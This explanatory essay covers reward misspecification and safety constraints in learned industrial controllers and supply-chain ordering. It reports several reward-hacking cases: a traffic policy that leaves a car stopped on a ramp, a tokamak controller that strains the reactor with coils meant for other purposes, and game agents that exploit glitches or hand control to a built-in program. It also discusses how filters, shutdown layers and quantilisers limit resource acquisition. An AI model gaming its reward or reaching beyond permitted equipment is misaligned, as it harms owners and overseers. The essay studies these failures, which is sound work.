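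This is also grade 2 behaviour in a planning model. A real battery given this schedule would presumably carry out only the difference between the two quantities, so the owner would not earn the forecast profit.

### The car that stops on the ramp

A solver finds gaps in constraints by exact calculation, while a learned controller finds gaps in its reward by trial and error. The controller's success depends partly on how capable it is. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) measured this dependence in simulated traffic and other tasks in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*.

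In their best-known case, cars join a motorway from a ramp. Most of the cars follow a standard model of human driving, while a learned policy sets the acceleration of the others. The researchers wanted short journeys but rewarded the policy for a high average speed, which seems like a similar goal. Policies with small neural networks merged their cars into the traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly, while policies with larger networks kept their cars stopped on the ramp.

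Stopping scores better because merging slows the other cars. Suppose ten cars are driving along the motorway at 30 metres per second, and another car merges, slowing all eleven cars to 25. If it stops on the ramp instead, the average speed is 300 ÷ 11, or about 27.3 metres per second, so the score is higher even though the stopped car never arrives. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), a later paper that uses the same case, adds that the stopped car blocks every car behind it on the ramp, so their journey times grow without limit.

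Pan and colleagues built nine faulty rewards of this kind, for simulated traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. In five of the nine, optimising the faulty reward lowered the true one. In four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size, so results from smaller networks gave little warning. The true reward also fell when the researchers let a traffic policy choose its acceleration in finer steps, although the faulty reward stayed about the same. Replacing a three-position valve with a continuously adjustable one is a similar change.

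The other four faulty rewards did not cause this harm. In the Atari game, the researchers rewarded agents for keeping a plane alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew the plane more skilfully, and the ordinary game score also rose. However, some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without doing anything.

Greater ability can even remove an exploit. Dharna and colleagues describe a Minecraft agent that collected rewards for tools it hadn't made, by using a glitch that displayed them in its inventory. Researchers had first trained the agent to imitate human players. A version trained only on the opening minutes of human games learned to make the tools properly. From then on, making them earned more than the glitch, because the agent couldn't use a fake tool to earn the larger rewards that came later. A more capable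 optimiser finds more loopholes but also gets more out of the intended route, and much depends on which earns more reward in the end. On the ramp, merging never scored better than stopping, so greater skill would not have led the policy back to merging.

The stopped car is a grade 2 case in a simulation, because braking was one of the actions the policy was supposed to control. It resembles the situation described by the theorems about regions that an objective ignores. The few people waiting on the ramp counted for little in an average dominated by the motorway, and the policy improved its score by keeping them waiting. But it gained no new roads, vehicles or controls.

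### What a degree of discomfort costs

Pan and colleagues use the term misweighting for a reward that includes the right considerations in the wrong proportions. Building control is especially prone to it because someone has to decide how many kilowatt-hours each degree away from a comfortable temperature is worth.

*An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* (2024) compared learned controllers with ordinary rules in simulated buildings, including a data centre. There, one learned controller earned a higher average reward than the rules but seemed to break the temperature limits more. The paper describes the extra violations as "ultimately profitable for the agent". In one test, temperatures reached 1.6°C above the permitted range and 2.4°C below it.

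Whether this is exploitation depends on what the owner meant by the limits. Like the workshop's penalty for extra machine hours, a penalty on discomfort lets the controller exceed the limit when the gain is large enough. If the reward treats an hour at one degree too warm as equal to 5 kWh, the controller should let the temperature drift whenever that saves more than 5 kWh. If the owner accepts that trade-off, the behaviour is heavy use, which is grade 1. If the equipment mustn't exceed the limit, the reward has a gap and the behaviour is grade 2. Some violations may be neither, since the paper attributes the low temperatures to the controller's difficulty in adapting when the comfort range changed for the summer.

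Real buildings also use figures that nobody measures directly. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe an installation where software estimated the heat entering each room from the whole unit's power and the size of the room's inlet pipe. An optimiser meant to raise that estimate for one room could do so by heating any other room on the same unit. The researchers don't report that any controller did this, but rewriting the objective would not close the gap without a better meter.

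### Two cases in physical equipment

First-hand accounts from physical machines are much harder to find. Of the 26 anecdotes that Dharna and colleagues collected, only two clearly happened on real equipment, and neither comes from a commercial plant.

One example involves a tokamak, an experimental fusion reactor that uses magnetic coils to hold extremely hot gas, called plasma, in place. Physicists at the Swiss Plasma Center, who had spent years refining conventional controllers for their tokamak, had thought it impossible to keep the plasma stable for two seconds. A controller trained by reinforcement learning did so, but partly by using coils meant for a different purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the reactor. Martin Riedmiller, a lead researcher on the project, recalled that the physicists acknowledged the new strategy but asked the team never to use it again because they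 feared it would eventually break the machine. The team removed those coils from the controller's available actions and retrained it, and the new version controlled the plasma without the strain.

This is the clearest case of an exploit on a live machine, and it is close to the boundary between grades 2 and 3. Grade 2 fits better because the team had connected the coils to the controller's outputs, so it gained no new access. One could argue for grade 3 on the grounds that the physicists had never intended anyone to use the coils for stability, so the controller took over equipment it had not been given for that purpose. Its reward covered the plasma but not wear, so it was rewarded for using any coil that helped, whatever the coil's intended purpose. Process plants have many similar devices, such as relief valves and backup pumps, that operators avoid using for routine control out of habit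 rather than because of a written rule.

The other case is an electronic circuit that became a radio. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the designs that score best, to connect transistors into a circuit that would oscillate 25,000 times a second. They deliberately left out capacitors, the components that normally set the rhythm. The algorithm produced a circuit that scored almost perfectly, but its output was nothing like a steady oscillation. The circuit was picking up radio signals from nearby computers and amplifying them, using the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. The scoring program sampled the output for only two milliseconds, and the signals looked steady over such a short time.

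The algorithm only changed switch settings, as it was meant to, so this too is grade 2. But the signal came from computers that had no part in the experiment. An optimiser restricted to a list of permitted actions can still benefit from things outside the system it controls. A cooling controller could similarly save energy by letting a neighbour's air conditioning cool a shared wall, and its log would show only ordinary setpoints.

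A third anecdote from the same collection involves a computer game but has a close parallel in industrial plants. Researchers were training teams of agents to fight small battles in StarCraft II, and the rewards rose as hoped. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to leave the area where they controlled their units. The game's built-in program then took over the units and fought well.

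The cooling plants and the Darmstadt heating network also hand control to conventional rules when the learned controller leaves its permitted range. If a training method credits the learned controller with the fallback controller's results, and the fallback performs better, the learned controller can score higher by breaking a limit. Training would then encourage it to give up control, whereas the usual worry is that an optimiser will resist being switched off. A penalty for each handover, similar to the Darmstadt penalty for training episodes that end early, would weaken this incentive. The StarCraft researchers instead changed the boundary in their training environment so that the built-in program couldn't take over. Their agents had been giving up control to exploit a gap in a simulation, which is grade 2 again.

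### Picking the luckiest error

Even with a well-written objective and sound constraints, a gap remains if the optimiser has to rely on estimates. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this problem the optimiser's curse in 2006. *Optimizer's curse*, an online reference entry, quotes their simplest example. Three options each have a true value of zero. Someone estimates each value with an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and picks the option with the highest estimate. On average, that estimate is 3/(2√π), or about 0.85, so it overstates the option's true value by that amount.

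Suppose a cooling plant would draw 500 kW under any of three settings, and a model's predictions are correct on average but have errors with a standard deviation of 10 kW. The setting with the lowest prediction probably looks best because of a favourable error, and its predicted draw will average about 491.5 kW. Operators who adopt it will measure 500 kW and won't get the predicted saving.

The curse grows with the number of options. When ten options are equally good, the winner looks 1.54 standard deviations too good on average. The figure rises to 2.5 with 100 options and about 3.2 with 1,000. Luo and colleagues' controller compared up to 100,000 candidates every five minutes. Similar settings share most of their errors, so the exaggeration should be smaller than the roughly 4.4 standard deviations expected if the errors were independent. It also shrinks when some options really are better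 than others. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed that pattern in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, which replaced some of their original figures because of an error in their simulation.

The standard remedy is to pull each estimate towards what is typical for similar options, pulling less reliable estimates harder. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis for this. It adds that the post's author co-wrote an overlapping article, published a year later, that used the same method.

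Suppose that true savings from new settings average zero, with a standard deviation of 3 kW. A model predicts that an unfamiliar setting will save 12 kW, with a standard error of 6 kW, and that a familiar one will save 6 kW, with a standard error of 1 kW. The expected saving is the prediction multiplied by a weight, which is the variance of true savings divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. For the unfamiliar setting the weight is 9/(9 + 36) = 0.2, which gives an expected saving of 2.4 kW. For the familiar one it is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9, which gives 5.4 kW, so the familiar setting is the better choice despite its smaller predicted saving.

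### Heading for conditions the model has never seen

Without such an adjustment, an optimiser tends to move a plant towards the conditions that its model predicts least accurately. Suppose 40 settings are equally good. The plant has often run at 20 of them, and the model predicts their power draw to within about 1 kW. The plant has never run at the other 20, where the typical error is 5 kW. The optimiser will almost always pick one of the untried settings, and the predicted power draw for that setting will be about 9 kW too low. This happens because only the untried settings have errors large enough to put them first, even though the objective doesn't reward novelty.

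Dharna and colleagues retell an extreme example from 2018. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate the video game Doom, then trained a controller entirely inside the imitation. The controller found ways of moving that stopped the imitation's monsters from ever firing, even when a fireball had started to form. The strategy failed in the real game, which doesn't have this weakness. This was a simulation, and it counts as grade 2 if one regards the learned model as part of the specification.

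*Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023), a case study of tests on a mobile robot, traces reward hacking in simulation either to a reward that differs from what its designers intended or to a bug or simplification in the simulator that the agent can exploit. An engineer can often tell which by running the strategy on the real system. A car that stops on the ramp would also raise the average speed on a real motorway. The trick with the monsters, however, stops working once the controller is outside the imitation.

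The heating network in Darmstadt may show a milder version of the same problem. The learned controller was cheaper to run than the old rules in simulation but not on the real network. We would expect this if training had tuned the controller to the simulator's errors, since nobody had chosen the old rules for their performance in the simulator. The evidence is weak, because the real tests were short and Lademann and colleagues did not identify a simulator error that the controller exploited.

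A controller that keeps learning on a live plant is partly protected from its own overestimates. When it tries a setting whose benefit it overestimated, the plant's response goes into the data, and the next round of training corrects the estimate. Luo and colleagues retrained their networks daily, which allowed this correction. They also penalised disagreement between networks, which has much the same effect as pulling uncertain estimates towards the average. A planning model for a power system that has not been built has no operating data to correct it.

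Learning from the plant doesn't help when the first attempt does the damage, as the physicists feared with the tokamak's coils, or when the instrument providing the data is wrong. If the cooling plant's master sensor had read 2°F too low, each day's retraining would have taught the networks that water up to 2°F over the limit was within it.

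## Constraint methods and what each one prevents

The tokamak team stopped the strain on its reactor by removing the coils from the controller's list of actions. Engineers more often leave an action available and limit its effects, either on average over many days or at every step. An average limit allows occasional bad days, which a limit at every step prevents, though it requires a good model of the plant. Both kinds of limit cover only the quantities that someone thought to list.

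### Turning a limit into a price

A constrained Markov decision process attaches a second number to each step. Besides the reward, every step has a cost, such as the number of degrees by which a hall exceeds its temperature limit. If J_r(π) is the expected sum of rewards under policy π, J_c(π) the expected sum of costs and d the limit, the problem is to

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

Most learning algorithms can maximise only one number, so researchers combine the two with a multiplier λ that is never negative:

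L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d).

If a policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive, and raising λ lowers L without bound. If the policy keeps to the limit, the minimum of L over λ is J_r(π), at λ = 0. The policy with the highest minimum is therefore the best one that respects the limit.

During training, the algorithm improves the policy for the current λ and estimates the policy's cost. It then raises λ if the cost is above d and lowers it if the cost is below. The multiplier is the penalty per unit of cost, and the value it settles at is the shadow price of the limit.

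Suppose a relaxed cooling plan uses 100 kWh a day and overheats a hall by 3 degree-hours, while a careful plan uses 130 kWh and overheats it by 1. The limit is 2 degree-hours a day. Both plans score the same if the penalty is 15 kWh per degree-hour. The controller picks the relaxed plan when the penalty is lower than that, which exceeds the limit and makes the penalty rise. It picks the careful plan when the penalty is higher, which makes the penalty fall. The controller ends up using each plan about half the time, so overheating averages 2 degree-hours a day.

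The guarantee covers only that average. A cold store that spoiled its stock every tenth day could still meet an average limit of 1 if that day had a cost of 10 and the other nine had a cost of 0, because (9 × 0 + 10) ÷ 10 = 1. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) points out that process plants typically need their limits to hold at every step, including during training, whereas the standard methods mainly address averages for trained policies.

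### What strictness costs in a heated house

In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) measured the downside of a strict temperature limit in a detailed simulation of a Brussels house with a heat pump. The controllers had to minimise electricity use while keeping the temperature within a range that narrowed when the family was at home. In the soft versions, each degree outside the range carried a fixed penalty. The strict versions were a predictive controller with a very large penalty and two learning controllers with an adjustable multiplier.

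| Controller | Electricity (kWh per m²) | Time outside the range (degree-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary thermostat-style control | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| Predictive control, soft | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| Predictive control, strict | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| Learner A (SAC), soft | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| Learner A (SAC), strict | 2.81 | 7.5 |
| Learner B (DDPG), soft | 2.13 | 14.3 |
| Learner B (DDPG), strict | 2.76 | 12.7 |

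These are averages over three two-week tests, and the soft versions use the highest penalty from the main comparison. With predictive control, the strict version used 7 per cent more electricity than the soft one, and with the learners it used about 30 per cent more. For the whole 192 m² house, avoiding one more degree-hour took 13 kWh with predictive control and 25 or 75 kWh with the learners. At lower penalties, it took well under 1 kWh.

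None of the strict controllers could keep the house within the range all the time, because a test could start outside the range and the house had no cooling. The limit was zero, so the learners' estimated cost always exceeded it, and the multiplier climbed to its ceiling of 100 in all ten training runs. In practice, that ceiling set the trade-off, and the researchers had chosen it, just as the workshop's owner chose the penalty for extra machine hours.

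For some problems, a large enough fixed penalty works as well as a strict limit. If the workshop's penalty for extra machine hours were €11 instead of €6, the solver would stay within 100 hours, because another hour adds only €10. A penalty that is too small can fail to enforce the limit. At the lowest penalties in the simulated house, the best plan was not to heat it at all.

### Harder problems and faster copies

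Constrained policy optimisation, which Joshua Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, aims to keep the policy within the limit during training. At each update, it estimates how small changes to the policy would affect the reward and the cost. It then picks the change with the highest predicted reward that stays close to the current policy and keeps the predicted cost under the limit. If the policy is already over the limit, the method makes a change to lower the cost. The limit still applies to the average cost, and the estimates are reliable only for small changes.

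*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) tested constrained policy optimisation and seven other constrained-learning methods on simulated industrial problems, including power generation, inventory and the blending of refinery products. Constrained policy optimisation kept violations within the budget in four of the problems. The best method, which combines similarly cautious updates with a Lagrangian multiplier, did so in five. On the blending problem and two batch-scheduling problems, no method both stayed within the budget and came within 35 per cent of the best possible reward. The researchers note that a conventional solver can find the best plan for such problems while enforcing every constraint. Learning by gradual improvement is difficult because a small change to a schedule can make it infeasible.

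Violations during training can be far more frequent. On one simulated driving task in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), the standard Lagrangian method had a violation rate of about 90 per cent, and the paper's improved version still had 50 per cent. Rates like these would rule out training on a live plant, however well the finished policy performed.

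Speed is still a reason to want learned controllers. In the simulated house, the predictive controller took about four seconds per decision, while a learned one took 22 millionths of a second. Engineers can train a neural network to copy a predictive controller, but the copy may not stay within the original's limits. Gerold, Brandner and Lucia (2026), in *Enhancing Control in Chemical Processes using Reinforcement from Human Feedback*, tried this on a simulated penicillin bioreactor, where the biomass would run short of oxygen if it grew too large. In runs from 100 starting conditions, the predictive controller never exceeded the biomass limit and scored 116 on average. A deliberately imperfect copy exceeded it three times and scored 96. Further training, which combined human preferences with a penalty for violations, produced a copy that scored 110 with no violations. That was the best of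 25 training runs, so a typical run may have done worse.

### Blocking actions before they happen

Methods that check each action don't depend on the policy having learned its limits. *Learning When to Act* (2026) compared a Lagrangian penalty with a rule that overrides any action predicted to cause a violation. Violation rates with the penalty were about 8 per cent on a simulated pendulum and 35 per cent on a simulated drone, while the override had none, by construction.

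The simplest constraint method is an action mask, which removes every action not on a list of permitted ones before the policy chooses. The list may depend on the current state. The cooling plant's 59 constraints on action values worked this way. The policy can never choose an action that the mask removes, but the mask doesn't predict what the remaining actions will do. It can also remove every action, as the cooling plant's filters sometimes did.

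A shield adds a prediction of where each action could lead. It uses a model of how the plant can respond, including under the worst disturbances, and a definition of unsafe states. Before operation starts, a program works backwards from the unsafe states to find every state from which some sequence of actions can avoid them indefinitely. During operation, the shield blocks any action that could take the plant outside this set.

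Suppose a tank overflows above 10 units. Up to 2 units can flow in each minute, and an open drain removes 2 units a minute but takes a minute to open. The controller has to order the drain open by the time the tank holds 8 units, because 2 more may arrive before it opens. It can therefore safely leave the drain closed for another minute only at 6 units or below. A simple mask that blocked the controller from leaving the drain closed at 9 units would act too late.

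The shield's guarantee holds only if the model covers everything the plant can do. If 3 units can flow in and the model doesn't allow for that, the tank can overflow despite the shield. The amount of computation also grows very quickly with the number of measurements. According to *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), the exact version doesn't scale beyond six continuous quantities, far fewer than the 50 that the cooling controller read.

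### Slowing down near the limit

A control barrier function measures how far the plant is from a limit. It is a function h of the state x that is zero or more when the state is safe. For the tank, h = 10 − level. The filter requires each action to satisfy

h(x at the next step) ≥ (1 − η) h(x now),

where η is a number above 0 and at most 1. If h starts at zero or more, it can never become negative. With η = 0.5 and a level of 6, h is 4 and must be at least 2 a minute later, so the level may rise to at most 8. From 8 it may rise only to 9. The permitted steps shrink as the tank fills.

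The filter takes the policy's proposed action and uses a model of the plant to find the closest action that satisfies the inequality. If the policy proposes adding 3 units at level 6, the filter adds 2. Most filters also include a safety margin for errors in the model. Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a step stays within the limit if the model's error is no larger than the margin and the equipment can carry out the action the filter needs.

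Margins that allow for a model's errors can become too small when the controller's policy changes. Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron set their margins to cover 95 per cent of the model's errors on the data they had collected. When they trained new policies for simulated drones, the margins covered as little as 3 per cent of the errors, because the new policies chose actions that were rare in the data. Larger margins didn't solve this, since they used up much of the drones' available thrust. Collecting data with more varied actions raised typical coverage to between 88 and 96 per cent.

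Equipment limits were harder to overcome. With 5 per cent more weight, a drone fell below its minimum altitude in every three-dimensional test, even when the filter had a far more accurate model. The extra weight had used up half the spare thrust. A filter could do equally little if a chiller were already running at full capacity on a hot afternoon.

The most important result for resource-seeking is that the filter didn't prevent violations of limits it didn't include. On six tasks with drones and a pole balanced on a cart, the main filtered learner never broke a limit that the filter enforced. But when the task was to fly a drone along a three-dimensional path, the filter enforced only the minimum altitude. The drone broke some other limit, such as its maximum speed or tilt, in 12.6 per cent of steps, compared with 12.2 per cent for a learner with no filter. Learners penalised for breaking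 any of the limits had no violations on that task.

### Checking for a way back to safety

A predictive safety filter uses a model to look for a plan that starts with the controller's proposed action, respects every limit and ends in a state known to be safe. If there is no such plan, the filter substitutes the nearest action that has one. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* used a simple version for a simulated car. The filter approved an action only if the car could then stop safely, and the paper reported no violations. Many industrial processes have no safe state as simple as a stopped car. A reactor, for example, may need cooling long after its feed stops.

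Engineers are starting to apply these filters to heavy equipment. *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (2026) adds them to a learned controller for a real loader. Without them, the loader strayed up to 1.9 metres from its planned path. The guarantee covers only the period that the filter looks ahead, and it may not hold if the machine starts in a bad position. In *Energy-Aware Path Following* (2026), a filter for an electric vehicle checked steering commands by looking a short way ahead. When the vehicle started as much as 4.2 metres off its path, the filter intervened often but still let it leave the permitted corridor at times.

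Filters can also enforce a limit that covers several hours. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility* (Jüni, Montazeri and colleagues, 2026) simulates a bedroom's heating, using past data from a Swiss research building. A grid operator could request higher or lower energy use in the room over a set period. The filter divides the remaining energy budget by the remaining time, so if 3 kWh remain with six hours to go, the average allowance is 0.5 kWh an hour. It lets the controller exceed this average early on and tightens the tolerance as the deadline approaches.

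Over a simulated month, the learned controller missed some of the operator's requests without the filter and met all of them with it. The filter raised the cost from 18.07 to 19.42 Swiss francs, about 7 per cent, and discomfort from 100.6 to 103.6 degree-hours. It limited energy use, so the room could still become uncomfortable.

A fallback controller, like the one in the Darmstadt heating network, needs only a few reliable sensors and a set of trusted rules. It fails if a sensor is wrong or if it takes over too late for the rules to bring the plant back into range.

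### Certifying a finished policy

Engineers can also check a policy once, after training, instead of correcting it at every step. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to eight simulated homes in Morocco that share a heating and cooling system. Under ordinary control rules, at least one home was outside the range of 20 to 26°C for 46.6 per cent of the time. One learned controller reduced that to 37.8 per cent and used 27.6 per cent less energy, while another reduced it to 15.4 per cent but used only 2.4 per cent less energy.

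The researchers then retrained the more careful controller with 99 per cent of the reward's weight on comfort, and certified that version. They estimated that the next temperature in an unrecorded situation could differ by up to about 1°C from that in the most similar recorded one. If every recorded temperature is at least that far inside the range, all temperatures should stay within it.

The certificate is weaker than it sounds. The proof requires recorded temperatures between about 21 and 25°C, but the paper reports only that they stayed between 20 and 26°C. The proof also relies on sensitivities estimated from simulated data and doesn't cover conditions far from those data. The paper doesn't report how much energy the certified controller used, so readers can't tell how much certification affected energy use.

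Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron certify a policy by testing it on new episodes. If at most 8 of 300 episodes are unsafe, they can state with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of an unsafe episode is no more than 5 per cent. This result doesn't rely on a model of the plant, but it applies only to that exact policy in the tested conditions. The cooling plant's engineers retrained their networks every day, so they would have needed new tests each time.

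### Shutdown systems the optimiser can't write to

Engineers add independent protection layers to process plants rather than relying on the controller to enforce its own limits. Each layer can prevent an accident even if the controller and the other layers fail. A typical set consists of an alarm that prompts an operator to act, an automatic shutdown system and a mechanical relief valve. The shutdown system has its own sensors, valves and simple logic. If the pressure passes a fixed value, it cuts the feed regardless of the optimiser's commands. The optimiser may be able to read the shutdown system's status but cannot change its settings.

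Engineers express the guarantee as a probability. Suppose the pressure gets out of control once in ten years, the operator fails to respond to one alarm in ten, and the shutdown system fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, an accident happens about once in 10 × 10 × 100 = 10,000 years. If an optimiser saves energy by running the plant closer to its limits, so that the pressure gets out of control every year, an accident happens about once in 1,000 years, and this added risk would not appear in the energy bill.

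The calculation also fails if the layers share a weakness. If the optimiser and the shutdown system read the same faulty sensor, both may fail to detect the danger. The separation between layers can also fail, as it did in 2017 when attackers used the Triton malware to reach and reprogram the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia.

On 3 December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other government agencies, representing seven countries in total, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The guidance is for operators who want to use AI in operational technology, the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. Its four principles are understanding the risks of AI, deciding whether a plant needs it, setting up governance and testing, and building in oversight and failsafe mechanisms.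 It warns that attackers could manipulate AI to bypass safety measures, that models can become less accurate as a plant changes, and that operators may lose the skill to run equipment by hand. According to the guidance, predictive models typically work close to the equipment, while language models typically work in business networks, sometimes on data exported from the plant. The systems with the broadest abilities therefore tend to be further from physical equipment and closer to purchasing and email.

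The guidance is voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act will impose binding duties on some systems. The Act treats AI as high-risk when used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers of such systems will have to manage risks, keep logs and allow for human oversight. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendment moved the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

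Many plant optimisers may fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk category. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that a component now counts as a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks. AI in machinery will follow separate rules from 2 August 2028. For AI in products, PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* adds that functions that only optimise performance will not automatically count as high-risk, provided their failure endangers nobody. A learned system that shuts off a water main to prevent flooding would probably be high-risk, but one that only lowers the water company's electricity bill probably would not be, even with access to the company's purchasing account.

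### Would these methods stop a controller from acquiring things?

Suppose a cooling controller can buy equipment, rent machines and open the valve to the neighbours' cold water, and its engineers want to prevent it from acquiring more than it needs. They might start by limiting its average spending to €1,000 a day. The controller could then spend nothing for nine days and €10,000 on the tenth without exceeding the limit.

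A barrier on each day's spending would prevent that. But if another euro of spending would still improve the objective, the best plan is to spend the full €1,000 every day. Optimisers often operate near their limits for this reason. Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron also trained two simulated running robots that were rewarded for speed but subject to a speed limit. One robot was close to the filter's limit on 69 per cent of its steps and the other on 99 per cent, while the drones were close to theirs on at most 3 per cent.

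A spending limit also leaves the controller other ways to get resources. If the limit counts purchases but not rent, the controller can rent. Even if it counts all payments, the controller can open the neighbours' valve, which costs no money. The engineers can add a limit for each method they think of, but the controller can still use any they miss, just as the drone kept to its minimum altitude while breaking its other limits. The shutdown system wouldn't stop the controller from taking the neighbours' water either, because doing so doesn't raise the pressure.

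A closed list of permitted actions, by contrast, excludes anything nobody added to it, so the real cooling controller couldn't have ordered a chiller even though no rule forbade it. One of Ramanujam and colleagues' simulated plants, which separates air into nitrogen, oxygen and argon, restricts its controller further, allowing it to choose only mixtures of production patterns recorded from past operation.

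A closed list of actions restricts a controller only as much as its broadest entry does. "Set the water temperature between 40 and 52°F" has limited effects, while "send a message to a supplier" could lead to almost anything. Even narrow actions can influence people. For example, a manager may buy a chiller if the controller lets the halls get warm. None of these methods removes the reason to acquire more resources. Leaving the valve for the neighbours' water off the list doesn't change that water's shadow price, so the controller would have an incentive to use the valve if someone later added it.

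Engineers can look for such incentives in a filter's log. If a policy repeatedly proposes actions that the filter has to correct, it has probably learned that those actions would increase its reward. Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron penalised these corrections during training, and most of the resulting drone policies were nearly safe even with the filter switched off. The penalty could also make the log less informative, because once a policy has learned to avoid corrections, its proposed actions no longer show what it would do without them.

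### Objectives that stop at enough

The other approach is to change how hard the optimiser searches. Satisficing, a term the economist Herbert Simon introduced in the 1950s, means accepting any option that meets a set standard. Industry uses it routinely. A temperature loop stops correcting when it reaches its setpoint, and the solver in Liebeskind and colleagues' predictive controller stopped once its plan was within 1 per cent of the best possible score. But an extreme plan can also meet the standard. If a plant needs 100 tonnes of clips, a plan that buys a second factory meets the target, and a satisficer may pick it if the search finds it first.

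A quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits how far the optimiser can depart from trusted behaviour. It starts with a policy that people already trust, such as the settings experienced operators choose and how often they choose each one. It ranks the policy's actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction q and draws one at random in proportion to the original probabilities.

A quantiliser that samples from the top fraction q of a trusted policy's actions can make no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under that policy. If p(a) is an action's original probability and c(a) the harm it does, the expected harm is at most the sum of c(a) × p(a)/q over all actions, which is 1/q times the original expected harm. Sampling from the top tenth therefore multiplies expected harm by at most ten. If the operators' choices cause €50 of expected damage a day, the quantiliser's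 choices will cause at most €500. This limit holds without anyone listing the kinds of harm in advance. The quantiliser also never takes an action that the operators would never take, such as opening the neighbours' valve.

The guarantee weakens when the quantiliser makes many separate choices. Three draws in a row can make a harmful sequence 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely as under the trusted policy. Drawing a whole day's plan at once keeps the factor at ten for that day, but requires a trusted distribution of whole-day plans. A quantiliser also can't choose any action that the trusted policy never takes. Much of the cooling plant's saving came from combinations of settings that the old rules had never produced.

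Impact penalties subtract points for changing the world more than the task requires. One version measures how much each action, compared with doing nothing, changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals. Opening the neighbours' valve would increase what the controller could do with cold water, so it would lose points. But a large enough saving outweighs the penalty. Opening the valve saves €9.60, so a penalty of €5 would not prevent it. "Doing nothing" is also a poor baseline for a plant, because a controller that stops acting may let a hall overheat.

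None of the published objectives for the deployed controllers described earlier includes a quantiliser or a penalty of this kind. Some contain simpler terms that discourage change, mostly to protect the controller's own equipment. The Darmstadt reward penalises switching machines on, and Gerold and colleagues' simulated bioreactor penalises abrupt changes in the feed. These terms would not penalise a controller for slowly taking a neighbour's water.

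## Competing for shared supply: shortage orders and electricity bids

A closed list of permitted actions can keep a cooling controller from taking a neighbour's water, but it protects rivals much less from an ordering or bidding system, because the list has to permit orders or bids. When buyers share a limited supply, or power plants compete for the same payments, an ordinary business objective can reward such a system for taking more at others' expense, using only permitted actions.

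### Ordering more than you need

Suppose a supplier has 100 units, two shops need 80 each, and the supplier divides the stock in proportion to orders. If both shops order 80, each gets 50. If one orders 160, it gets 160/240 of the stock, or about 67 units, and the other gets 33. The second shop then has a reason to inflate its order too, and if both order 160, each gets 50 again.

Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, call this the rationing game. In their model, identical retailers place orders before anyone knows how much the manufacturer will produce. If output falls short, each gets a share in proportion to its order; otherwise, each gets its full order and has to keep any excess. They prove that in equilibrium, where no retailer can do better by changing only its own order, retailers order more than they would with unlimited supply.

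The risk of receiving the whole order keeps orders finite. Suppose the supplier in the example is equally likely to have 100 units or plenty. If being one unit short costs a shop four times as much as having one too many, each shop orders 100 in equilibrium. If it costs eight times as much, each orders 200. In both cases, each shop gets 50 units in a shortage. When supply is plentiful, each is left with 20 units it didn't need in the first case and 120 in the second. If shops can cancel or return the excess for free, the only limit on orders is the largest number the order form accepts.

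Inflated orders can also hurt customers of a supplier that previously had no shortage. *Supply Chain Networks* (2026) gives an example in which one supplier can fill only half its orders. An inflated order raises demand on a second, undamaged supplier from 20 units to 30, but that supplier can deliver only 22.5. Total deliveries rise from 25 units to 27.5 because the order draws on the second supplier's spare capacity, but one customer loses a quarter of its supply to another customer.

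Bray, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect*, found a form of ration gaming among 73 Chinese hypermarkets that share a warehouse. A store had a 12.8 per cent chance of ordering a product on a given day when the warehouse's stock of it was in its lowest tenth, compared with 9.6 per cent when the warehouse was reasonably well stocked with it. The warehouse filled orders in the sequence they arrived, so a store could gain by ordering early but not by exaggerating how much it wanted.

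Software suggested most of these orders. Each morning it calculated a quantity for every product from ten variables, which did not include the warehouse's stock. Staff could see that stock and changed about 10 per cent of the suggestions. People therefore probably caused the rush to order, but an optimiser that also received the warehouse figure could learn the same behaviour. Amazon's inventory policy could not have learned it, because its training left out any effect of its orders on deliveries.

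### What learned and language-model buyers do

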